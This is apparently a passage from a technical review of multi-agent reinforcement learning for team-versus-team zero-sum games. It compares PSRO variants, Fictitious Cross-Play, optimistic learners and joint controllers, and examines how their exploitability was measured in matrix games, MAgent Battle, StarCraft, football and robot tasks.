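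In Heterogeneous-PSRO, the team plays a batch of games against the fixed mixture of opponents and estimates the advantage of each joint action it took. The algorithm then updates the players one at a time in random order. After each update, it multiplies the recorded advantages by the new probability of that player's action divided by the old one. If a player has raised the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.6, rounds with that action count 1.2 times as much for the next player. Later players therefore learn from the same games as if the earlier players had already been using their updated policies. Sequential-PSRO passes the updated policies along a chain of players for the same purpose. In both methods, the players need to share this information only during training.

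The justification is an identity that both methods take from Kuba and colleagues. For fixed opponents, the advantage of a joint action splits into one term per player:

$$A(a_1,\dots,a_N) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} A_m(a_m \mid a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

Each term is the gain from player $m$'s action when earlier players have already chosen theirs and later players follow their current policies. If each player in turn finds an action with a positive term, the sum is positive and the team improves. With suitably limited steps, the team's reward never falls from one update to the next.

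### What the best-response step actually finds

The guarantees of all these methods assume that the training step returns a team best response. In practice, the step is usually a run of MAPPO or a similar algorithm, in which each player improves its own policy. Xu and colleagues do this even in their small matrix games, updating each player towards its own best action given how its teammates currently play. Keeping the opponents fixed removes one cause of failure, but each player still averages over its partners' current play.

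How quickly this becomes a problem follows from the formula for a fixed all-1 opponent. Players who start by tossing coins move towards 0 only if

$$2^{N-1} < N + C.$$

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, $N = 3$ and $C = 1.5$, so the condition becomes $4 < 4.5$ and just holds. The game requires $C$ to be smaller than $N$, so the right-hand side is always below $2N$. With four players a side, the left-hand side is 8 and the right-hand side is below 8. Coin-tossing players therefore fail in every version of this game with four or more players a side.

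PSRO cannot detect this failure. With ten players a side, the new team trains against all-1, ends at all-1 and earns 0. PSRO therefore finds no team that beats the current mixture, and it stops. An estimate of exploitability from the same kind of training run would also be 0, while the true value is $2C$, or 6 with $C = 3$. Restarting the training many times and keeping the best result would help, but with random individual starting probabilities at least 98% of starts fail at this size. Success would take at least 50 attempts on average, and that number grows exponentially with team size.

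The mixture of opponents also affects which policy the learners move towards. If three independent learners start by tossing coins and their opponents mix coin-tossing with all-1, the learners move towards 0 only when coin-tossing has less than a quarter of the weight. A Nash meta-solver drops coin-tossing as soon as all-1 beats it. A uniform meta-solver gives it half the weight and then a third, and both times the new team returns to all-1.

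Sequential updates do not repair this. Suppose three players are at all-1 against a fixed all-1 team, and consider a joint switch to all-0. The first player to switch changes the team's reward from 0 to −1, the next from −1 to −2, and the last from −2 to 1.5. The terms in the identity are

$$-1, \qquad -1, \qquad +3.5,$$

which add up to the team's gain of 1.5. The identity holds, but an algorithm that moves only when a player's own term is positive never takes the step to −1. Since the players are interchangeable, no other order helps. The guarantee that the reward never falls is compatible with its never rising again.

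The same happens in the 2-against-2 game. Starting from (0,0) against opponents who always choose 0, team 1's joint switch has the terms −2 and +3 in one order and −1 and +2 in the other, so either order starts with a loss. Both methods begin each best response with fresh policies, which would probably avoid this particular trap, but neither can leave it once inside. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* also lets one player change at a time, but its teams get out because their members sometimes choose a worse action.

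*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* claims more than this allows. Its theorem states that sequential updates find a reply at least as good as the one a shared policy finds, and the paper concludes from this that Heterogeneous-PSRO is at most as exploitable as Team-PSRO. The proof notes that separate policies include all shared ones and assumes that the sequential procedure finds the best separate policies, but a learner may stop before reaching that optimum. The best-response step follows the updates of HAPPO, which the paper says converges to a Nash equilibrium when the opponents are fixed. For a team facing fixed opponents, that equilibrium can be a local optimum like all-1.

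Liu and colleagues offer a compromise in which the number of joint deviations that an equilibrium must withstand grows by a fixed amount with each added player, instead of multiplying. The resulting equilibrium may still fail against deviations outside the chosen set. When twenty players all play 1, they have 1,048,575 possible joint deviations, of which only one is profitable. A method that tested 10,000 of them at random would find the profitable one about 1% of the time.

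### Discounting partners' mistakes

Fixing the averaging problem requires changing how teammates learn. *Optimistic* learners give less weight to bad results, on the assumption that a partner who is still learning caused them. In the oldest version, distributed Q-learning, a player raises its estimate of an action when the result is better than expected and ignores the result otherwise. In the game from Zhu and colleagues, where two players earn 3 for choosing A together and lose 6 if only one does, the estimate for A climbs to 3 after enough joint successes, however rare they are. *Hysteretic* Q-learning is milder because it still lowers its estimates, but more slowly than it raises them.

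These methods work with small value tables but less well with neural networks. A network's estimates contain errors, and a learner that gives more weight to upward corrections keeps the errors that overestimate an action's value. Zhao and colleagues observed this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst performance.

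OptiMAPPO makes one change to MAPPO, replacing negative advantages with zero so that the policy update is optimistic. Good results still make an action more likely, but the update no longer directly lowers an action's probability after bad results.

The effect on Zhu and colleagues' game is easy to calculate. When both players choose at random, the expected reward is −2.33. Choosing A gives an advantage of 5.33 when the partner also chooses A, which happens a third of the time, and a negative one otherwise. Choosing B gives 2.33 when the partner avoids A, which happens two thirds of the time. After clipping, the averages are

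$$A:\ \tfrac13 \times 5.33 = 1.78, \qquad B:\ \tfrac23 \times 2.33 = 1.56,$$

so A is now ahead, whereas ordinary MAPPO gives it −0.67 against +0.33 for B. Repeating the calculation for other starting points shows that the players move towards A if they begin with a probability above 0.3 of choosing it. The threshold without clipping was 0.4, and random players start at 0.33, between the two.

Clipping thus lets learners reach the global equilibrium from more starting points, but not from all of them. A pair that has settled on B stays there, because occasional attempts at A pull the expected reward below 0, so every round of joint B looks like a success. The gain is similarly limited in the all-1 game. Against a fixed all-1 team with $C = 1.5$, four coin-tossing players move towards 0 with clipping but not without it, while five still move towards 1 even with clipping.

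Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Claus and Boutilier's matrix games, which they repeated for 25 rounds. The table gives the average reward per round.

| | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | OptiMAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game (best possible: 11) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Penalty game, no penalty (best possible: 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty game, penalty of 25 to 100 (best possible: 10) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

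In the climbing game, HAPPO and HATRPO, in which teammates update in turn, did no better than MAPPO, in which players update simultaneously. This confirms the objection above. Two general exploration methods also stopped at a payoff of 7.

OptiMAPPO outperformed its strongest competitors on 13 of 19 larger cooperative tasks and matched them on the other six. In one Overcooked kitchen, only one of the HAPPO players ended up delivering dishes, while the OptiMAPPO players learned to walk in a circle so that both delivered. In a task where a simulated robot with 17 separately controlled parts had to stand up, OptiMAPPO's rewards rose much more steadily during training than those of the other methods, which swung widely. Because clipping discards the information in bad results, OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks.

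According to a theorem in the same paper, the best policy remains a fixed point of the clipped update. A learner already playing that policy will therefore keep playing it, but the theorem does not guarantee that other learners will reach it.

### Learning from the best partner action

Zhu and colleagues' MaxMax Q-learning aims directly at the value an action would have if the partners did their part. A player usually cannot see its partners' choices, but it can see the situation that results. In a game without randomness, every situation that could follow from the player's own action corresponds to something its partners could do. The method therefore looks for the best of those situations:

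$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \max_{s'}\Big[R(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(s',a'_i)\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ ranges over the possible next situations, $R$ is the reward for the change from $s$ to $s'$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The name comes from the two maxima, one over what the partners could bring about and one over the player's own next action.

Two neural networks learn the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each measurement of the next situation. In most of the tests, the algorithm drew 15 points from this range, added the situation that actually followed, and learned from the most valuable of them. If the best point it finds is always within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true best one, the error in the values is at most $K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for some constant $K$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is $100K\varepsilon$, so small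 misjudgements can lead to much larger errors.

Zhu and colleagues compared MaxMax Q-learning with independent and hysteretic learners over eight runs per task. In one task, two agents had to enter a target zone together and received a penalty if only one was inside. The average scores, where higher is better, were −15.7 for MaxMax Q-learning, −19.1 for the hysteretic learners and −30.9 for the independent ones. With a larger penalty, the scores were −18.0, −50.1 and −60.3 respectively, so the hysteretic learners went from nearly matching MaxMax Q-learning to falling far behind it.

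The method has three weaknesses. The percentile range can cut off extreme outcomes that the partners produce less than 5% of the time, and these may include a rare joint success. A player who knows the best reward each action can bring also can't tell which to take when several are equally good. In the penalty game, a and c can both earn 10, but one player may pick a while the other picks c. Finally, the team has to find the good joint action before it can learn its value, and ten players choosing by coin toss all play 0 only once in 1,024 rounds on average.

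### Optimism when rewards are noisy

An optimistic learner cannot tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. Suppose a single player can take a safe 3 or a gamble that pays 10 or −10 with equal chances, and so is worth 0 on average. A player who chooses each half the time expects 1.5. With negative advantages set to zero, the average advantage is 1.5 for the safe option and 4.25 for the gamble. The player shifts towards the gamble, whose average stays larger however far the shift goes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards can lead their method to a worse policy. They suggest shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them, but leave tests with random rewards to later work.

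For two-team games this matters even if the game has no randomness, because PSRO and Fictitious Cross-Play draw a different opponent each time. For example, a team in rock-paper-scissors might face opponents who play Paper half the time and Scissors half the time. Rock wins half its games and loses the others, so it averages 0. Scissors wins half and draws the others, so it averages 0.5. If the team's expected reward is at least 0, clipping removes the difference between a loss and a draw, so Rock and Scissors have the same average clipped advantage and the team never learns that Scissors is better. The method would work better if the value function, which the team uses only in training, also received the identity of the opponent. If the team is equally likely to play Rock and Scissors, the average clipped advantage is then 0.25 for Rock and 0.5 for Scissors.

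The problem is worse for MaxMax Q-learning, because its derivation assumes that state transitions are not random. It beat the other methods in one test with random transitions, but that test had no opponents. Used directly in self-play, it would value the team's actions by the results of the opponents' worst mistakes, as if the opponents were partners. Training against fixed opponents avoids part of this problem, which is a reason to use optimistic learning in the best-response step of PSRO or Fictitious Cross-Play.

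### One controller per team

The most direct solution is to let one program choose the actions of the whole team, as AlphaStar does for all the units of its army. The program compares joint actions directly, so it never has to average over what partners might do. It can also randomise over joint actions with any probabilities.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, which makes a joint policy harder to train. In the grid battle used by Liu and colleagues, each agent has 21 actions, so a team of three has 9,261 joint actions, a team of six about 86 million, and a team of sixteen about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$. Their version of PSRO with a joint policy was the least exploitable method with three and six agents per side, but it lost its lead in larger battles.

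A controller can avoid listing the joint actions by choosing them one player at a time, since any joint distribution is a product of conditional ones:

$$\mu(a_1,\dots,a_N) = \mu(a_1)\,\mu(a_2 \mid a_1)\cdots\mu(a_N \mid a_1,\dots,a_{N-1}).$$

For eleven football players, the controller makes eleven choices among 19 actions. Unlike in the sequential updates above, each player's action depends on the actions already chosen. Against a fixed all-1 team of three, the controller can learn that after two 0s the last player should also choose 0, which earns 1.5 instead of −2. It can then learn that the middle player should follow a 0 with a 0, which leads to 1.5 instead of −1, and finally that the first player should choose 0, which leads to 1.5 instead of 0. No player has to accept a loss during this process, but the controller still has to try enough sequences of 0s to discover the payoff.

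Players trained this way need a reliable connection throughout the game, because each player's action depends on what the others are doing at that moment and often on what they can see. This suits a program that commands a whole army from one computer. Separate robots, or players in a game that forbids communication, would have to act without the information their policy depends on.

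## What experiments have measured

In games small enough to list every joint action, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly and so check whether a method reached the global equilibrium. In larger games, they have to train an opposing team and see how much it wins, so the result depends on how well that team learned to cooperate.

### Small games with exact payoffs

Xu and colleagues ran their game of all-0 and all-1 for up to 1,000 steps, with three players on each side, $C = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

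| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fictitious Cross-Play | Global equilibrium after 85 steps |
| PSRO with a Nash mixture | Global equilibrium after 102 steps |
| Online Double Oracle, which combines PSRO with online learning | Global equilibrium after 561 steps |
| PSRO with a uniform mixture | Exploitability of 0.31 after 1,000 steps |
| Self-play methods | Exploitability above 1.4 after 1,000 steps |

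A team gains 1.5 by switching together from all-1 to all-0, so the self-play methods evidently ended at or near all-1. The figures seem to count only one team's gain, as counting both would give 3. The uniform mixture did better but still included its early policies. If a fifth of a mixture were all-1 and the rest all-0, it would lose 0.3 per game to all-0.

The difference between 85 and 102 steps means little. In both methods, each step moves a player 10% of the way towards its better action, so a player needs about 37 steps to go from choosing an action half the time to choosing it 99% of the time. The 17-step difference is less than half of that. Relearning also takes very little training in this game, because a new team has no basic skills to learn.

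In rock-paper-scissors with interchangeable players, Xu and colleagues started every method at Rock and gave each 30,000 steps. PSRO split its steps into 30 rounds, and Fictitious Cross-Play split its steps into 15 rounds, training two policies in each. Self-play and fictitious self-play ended at Scissors. PSRO circled the global equilibrium and approached it slowly, while Fictitious Cross-Play reached it quickly.

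PSRO also ended at Scissors when each new team continued from the previous one. This is because the payoffs let a team go from Rock to Paper, and from Paper to Scissors, by changing one player at a time, but going from Scissors back to Rock requires both players to change at once.

*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* used the version with roles, where self-play instead cycled from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. Scissors is a fragile equilibrium in this version because player 2 loses nothing by switching to $a$ and gains if player 1 still sometimes chooses $a$. Once player 2 has switched, player 1 gains by switching too.

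In the same paper's matrix game, Team-PSRO stopped at an exploitability of 2.95. At the global equilibrium, team 1 earns 2.2. Team-PSRO left team 2 always playing one joint action, against which a coordinated team 1 earns 4, and left team 1 with a mixture that guarantees it only 1.05. Team 2's strategy therefore accounts for 1.8 of the exploitability and team 1's for the other 1.15.

### Seek, attack or defend

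Xu and colleagues also designed a game with more actions. Each player either seeks a reward at a level from 0 to $A$, attacks, or defends. Higher levels give larger rewards, but only if teammates seek at nearly the same level. If two opponents attack and nobody defends, the team loses its whole reward. A team's score is its own reward minus the other team's.

Suppose two teams of four play, and each player who seeks at the top level earns $A$ for their team. If all eight seek, the score is 0. A player who attacks alone achieves nothing, and their team loses by $A$. If two teammates attack together, they give up $2A$ but wipe out the opponents' $4A$, so their team wins by $2A$. Everyone seeking is therefore a local equilibrium, but two teammates can do better by attacking together.

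Xu and colleagues tested self-play, fictitious self-play, follow the regularised leader, replicator dynamics, multiplicative weights and counterfactual regret minimisation, and none reached the global equilibrium. Fictitious Cross-Play and PSRO with a Nash mixture both reached it, and Fictitious Cross-Play needed fewer steps. PSRO did about as badly as self-play when new teams continued training from old ones, as it also did in rock-paper-scissors.

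The exploitability measure in this experiment uses only three opposing teams: one where everyone seeks, one where two players attack and one where one player defends. These three are enough to identify the global equilibrium. Xu and colleagues give that equilibrium as a mixture of the three with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which is correct for teams of four. Every other joint action loses on average to this mixture. If none of the three teams beats a policy, the mixture doesn't beat it either, so the policy can contain only those three joint actions. Their payoffs allow only one set of probabilities, which is the equilibrium itself. A score of zero therefore shows that a policy is the global equilibrium, but the size of a positive score is not the same as team exploitability.

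### How much self-play is too much

In Fictitious Cross-Play, the main policy plays against itself in a fraction $\eta$ of its games. Xu and colleagues found that, in the seek-attack-defend game, this policy ended at the local equilibrium when $\eta$ was 1 or 0.8, and at the global equilibrium when $\eta$ was 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0. It needed the fewest steps when $\eta$ was 0.6.

The payoffs predict a limit between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose that the main policy always seeks and the counter policy has found the joint attack, and that all games against saved opponents are against this attack. Without a defender, the main team loses these games by $2A$. If one player defends, the team keeps $3A$ and wins by $A$, a gain of $3A$. In self-play, where nobody attacks, that player's choice costs the team $A$. A player therefore prefers to defend if

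$$3(1-\eta) - \eta > 0,$$

or $\eta < 0.75$. As in the game of all-0 and all-1, the main policy's players can respond one at a time, so the experiment doesn't test games where the answer has to be joint.

A second ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method, tested whether Fictitious Cross-Play should restart from scratch in each round. According to the text of the 2023 paper, the method took 523 steps without restarting and 943 with it, but according to the caption beneath the corresponding curves, the version without restarting converged more slowly. Because of this contradiction, the ablation is not evidence for or against the argument that keeping earlier skills saves time.

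### Three against three on a grid

MAgent Battle is a fighting game on a grid. An agent can move to a nearby square or attack an adjacent one. It has 10 health points and loses 2 with each hit it takes. A team earns 0.1 for a hit and 10 for a kill, and the other team loses the same amount. Xu and colleagues trained each method for 100 million frames on a 15-by-15 grid with three agents per team. They then froze the trained team and trained an opposing team against it with MAPPO for 20 million frames. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds, with the spread in brackets.

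| Method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 (0.80) | 782 |
| Neural Replicator Dynamics | 26.72 (1.43) | 1143 |
| PSRO, uniform mixture | 24.63 (3.35) | 1495 |
| PSRO, Nash mixture | 22.54 (1.65) | 1544 |
| Online Double Oracle | 21.76 (2.19) | 1589 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 (1.87) | 1627 |
| Fictitious Cross-Play | 10.62 (2.73) | 1832 |

If these figures add up both terms of team exploitability, which are equal in a symmetric game, the trained opponents beat self-play by about 14 points per game, or roughly one and a half kills, and Fictitious Cross-Play by about 5 points, or roughly half a kill. The four methods in the middle of the table, with values from 21 to 25, are too close to rank with only three seeds, but Fictitious Cross-Play did far better than all of them.

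The agents trained by self-play stood at the edge of the map and attacked in the opponents' direction without ever advancing. An agent that advances alone faces three opponents and usually dies, so no agent has a reason to go first, even though three agents advancing together can win. This is a clear example, in a game with many moves, of a local equilibrium that is not global. The opposing team that Xu and colleagues trained scored highest against this policy, so it evidently found a way to win.

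PSRO agents attacked readily but tended to rely on one kind of attack. Fictitious Cross-Play agents waited for opponents to come close and then attacked together, but against passive opponents they sometimes waited until the game ended in a tie. An equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent but may not fully exploit a weak one.

Part of PSRO's disadvantage comes from how the experiment divided the training. Each PSRO policy started from scratch and trained for 5 million frames, while the main policy in Fictitious Cross-Play kept learning for 50 million. But training time alone cannot explain the results, because self-play trained one policy for all 100 million frames and did worst.

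An Elo rating predicts how often one player beats another. The 205-point difference between Fictitious Cross-Play and fictitious self-play corresponds to the higher-rated player winning about 76% of games. The rating depends on which opponents are in the pool, and it places them all on a single scale, though no such scale exists for rock-paper-scissors. The two measures in this table rank the methods in the same order, which makes the result more convincing.

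### When the trained opponent fails

A trained opposing team cannot earn more on average than a team best response, so its score is, apart from chance variation, a lower bound on what a coordinated team could win. A high score proves that a policy is exploitable, but training may miss a weakness and produce a low score anyway.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence of how large that failure can be. They trained three methods in MAgent Battle with 3 to 16 agents a side and tested each result against five kinds of opposing team, again averaging over three seeds. With 16 agents a side, the estimates were:

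| Opposing team | Sequential-PSRO | Team-PSRO | PSRO with a joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates update in turn | 13.4 | 25.4 | 26.9 |
| One joint policy controls the team | −1.7 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Teammates share a policy | −10.2 | −7.9 | 6.4 |
| Teammates learn independently | −0.6 | 16.8 | 22.2 |
| Random actions | −6.9 | −3.4 | −2.7 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rows as opponents that differ in how well they can exploit a policy. But a game-theoretic guarantee depends only on the best possible opponent, so the highest number in each column is the most informative, and the others understate how exploitable the policy is. If tested only against shared-policy opponents, Sequential-PSRO would seem almost impossible to beat, though another opposing team earned 13.4 against it.

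In a symmetric game, a best response cannot average below zero, because the opposing team could average zero by copying the frozen policies. A trained team with a negative average has therefore not found a best response. Against Sequential-PSRO and Team-PSRO, the trained shared-policy opponents did even worse than opponents that acted at random.

The joint controller's results are another sign of failure. The controller can represent every policy available to the other opponents, so with perfect training it would earn at least as much as any of them. But for all three methods and all four team sizes, it earned less than the team whose members updated in turn. There were evidently too many joint actions for it to learn well, even with three agents a side.

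Taking only the strongest opponent found in each case gives the following estimates.

| Agents per side | Sequential-PSRO | Team-PSRO | PSRO with a joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 13.4 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

Sequential-PSRO is the least exploitable method with 12 and 16 agents a side and the most exploitable with three. Weaknesses become harder to find as teams grow, so its lower estimated exploitability with 16 agents than with six doesn't show that it works better with large teams.

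*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* reprints the figures for 6, 12 and 16 agents as results for Heterogeneous-PSRO, under a different name for the measure. Because the numbers are the same, they do not independently confirm the result. The paper also identifies the bracketed figures beside each estimate as win rates. With 16 agents a side, the strongest opposing team won only 43% of its games against the least exploitable of the three methods. It still earned more than it lost on average, so even that method had not reached a global equilibrium.

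Estimates from different experiments are not comparable. In battles with three agents a side, Xu and colleagues report 22.5 for PSRO with a Nash mixture, while Liu and colleagues report 5.7 for Team-PSRO against shared-policy opponents. Both methods train their policies with MAPPO. Differences in training time, map or scoring could account for the gap.

Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent is noisy even without teams. *GARIP* (2026), a paper on two-player zero-sum games, calculated exploitability exactly for small poker games but used a freshly trained opponent to estimate it in the larger Coin Game. Over ten seeds, this opponent earned −1.72 ± 2.22 against plain self-play and −0.04 ± 2.84 against fictitious self-play. The variation is larger than the difference between the two self-play methods.

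Some researchers also use "exploitability" for a measure that leaves out gains from teammates changing policy together. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average gain each player could get by changing policy alone, which is an adequate measure for games between two players but not between two teams.

A better test would use several kinds of opposing team, restart each several times and report the highest score. Researchers could also check the test on a game with a known weakness, such as Xu and colleagues' game with ten players a side.

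### StarCraft and the limits of a near-zero estimate

*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* also compares Heterogeneous-PSRO with Team-PSRO on three StarCraft maps where teams contain different types of units. Heterogeneous-PSRO's estimated exploitability was about 0 on all three maps. Team-PSRO's was much higher, and the difference grew with team size.

The researchers then played both against teams trained with three other methods: HAPPO and MAPPO from the previous section, and the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which predicts the team's actions as a sequence. The table gives win rates in percent.

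| Players per side | Method | Against MAT | Against HAPPO | Against MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Heterogeneous-PSRO | 34 | 56 | 98 |
| 5 | Team-PSRO | 7 | 7 | 100 |
| 8 | Heterogeneous-PSRO | 89 | 72 | 99 |
| 8 | Team-PSRO | 18 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | Heterogeneous-PSRO | 59 | 85 | 100 |
| 10 | Team-PSRO | 20 | 10 | 95 |

Heterogeneous-PSRO's 34% win rate against MAT on the smallest map is hard to reconcile with an exploitability near 0. Both sides have the same units, so a team at a global equilibrium would not lose on average to any opponent. If the reward reflects wins and losses, a team that wins 34% of its games can break even only if at least 32% are draws. With fewer draws, MAT's team was winning on average, and the exploitability estimate missed this.

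Team-PSRO won nearly every game against MAPPO, which also uses a shared policy, but almost none against HAPPO, whose agents have separate policies. Results against a single opponent can therefore be misleading. Heterogeneous-PSRO was much more consistent, which is better evidence for it than the near-zero estimate.

### Football

Xu and colleagues scaled Fictitious Cross-Play up to the full eleven-a-side game in Google Research Football, training for 100 rounds. They considered the game too complex to estimate exploitability, so they compared goals and wins. Their team won over 94% of its games against both the hardest built-in opponent and TiKick, which learned from recorded games before improving by reinforcement learning. It outscored each by at least 2.7 goals per game on average. They also compared it with a PSRO-based agent, using that agent's published scores because its code and model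 were not available. In their 2025 paper on the generalised version, Xu and colleagues again report a win rate of over 94%.

These results show that the team was stronger than the ones it played in 2023, but not that it had reached a global equilibrium. In football, as Xu and colleagues point out, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Teams trained specifically to beat the built-in easy, medium and hard opponents won by 12.83, 5.54 and 3.15 goals on average. Fictitious Cross-Play did about as well against the medium and hard opponents without having trained against them. Training a team specifically to beat a frozen Fictitious Cross-Play team would have given at least a lower bound on how much a specialised team could win by.

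In five-a-side football with a built-in goalkeeper, Liu and colleagues found that teams trained with Sequential-PSRO had a higher Elo rating and a better goal difference than teams trained with Team-PSRO or a version of PSRO with independent learners. They also passed much more than the Team-PSRO teams. More passing suggests better cooperation, but a team can pass well and still have a weakness that only a joint attack would reveal.

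In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues trained a strong team for full eleven-a-side football without recorded examples, by combining self-play with a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult training tasks. Self-play may therefore produce a team that plays well even if it does not find the best response to every joint tactic.

### The large successes of team self-play

The best-known results in team games came from self-play and related methods. OpenAI Five, a system for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, beat the world champions. For The Win, DeepMind's system for a Capture the Flag video game, reached human level. Agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game learned to use objects as tools. Xu and colleagues acknowledge all three as successes.

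These results contradict the claim that self-play always leaves teams in poor local equilibria. They are consistent with the theorem about Xu and colleagues' game, which covers only learners with certain starting policies in that game. A team at an equilibrium that no single player can improve on may still beat the best human teams. In a long game, opponents may also change enough to make an old equilibrium unstable, and teammates may find a joint plan through a series of changes that each help a little.

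OpenAI Five also trained against its past versions, and For The Win trained a whole population of agents, so neither used pure self-play. Training against past opponents can help a great deal without solving the problem. In MAgent Battle, fictitious self-play reduced estimated exploitability from 28.66 to 21.21 and raised the Elo rating by 845 points, but Fictitious Cross-Play halved the remaining exploitability.

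Matches against human champions are a demanding test because professional teams plan together and talk during play, so they can use many joint tactics that an independent learner might never try. However, a professional team plays a limited number of games and has to win with tactics it already knows or can invent quickly. A team trained against a frozen copy of the agents can practise one unusual attack for millions of games. Beating champions is therefore strong evidence of skill but weak evidence that no such attack would work.

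### Teams of robots

*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained teams of three drones in three stages. The drones first learned basic skills, then learned a team strategy by self-play while the skills stayed fixed, and finally trained both together. The method won 82.9% of games on average against rule-based opponents and self-play without separate skill and strategy levels, and 71.5% against a version without the third stage. The drones switched roles and flew in coordinated formations.

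In this system, a central program chooses the strategy and each drone controls its own movements. Each team therefore acts as one player at the strategic level, so the problem of independent teammates does not arise there, though it could still arise in the movements. The win rates compare the method with its rivals, but they do not measure how much a team trained specifically against it could win.

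Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, had two teams of mobile robots compete to build a two-storey structure with enough material for only one team. The agents trained by self-play with a central value function and developed strategies for attack and defence. The main difficulty was making the learned cooperation work outside the training simulator, where all robots finish their actions at the same time. Real robots take different amounts of time, so a joint plan can fail even when every robot carries out its own part.

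In the two-team contest, the success rate fell from 73% in the training simulator to 43% in a more realistic one with unsynchronised actions. Further training from situations collected in the realistic simulator, combined with random variation in the simulated physics, raised the success rate there to 67%, with a spread of 12 percentage points. Exploitability calculated in a simulator would not include this kind of failure, because the calculation assumes that teammates act exactly when their policies expect them to.
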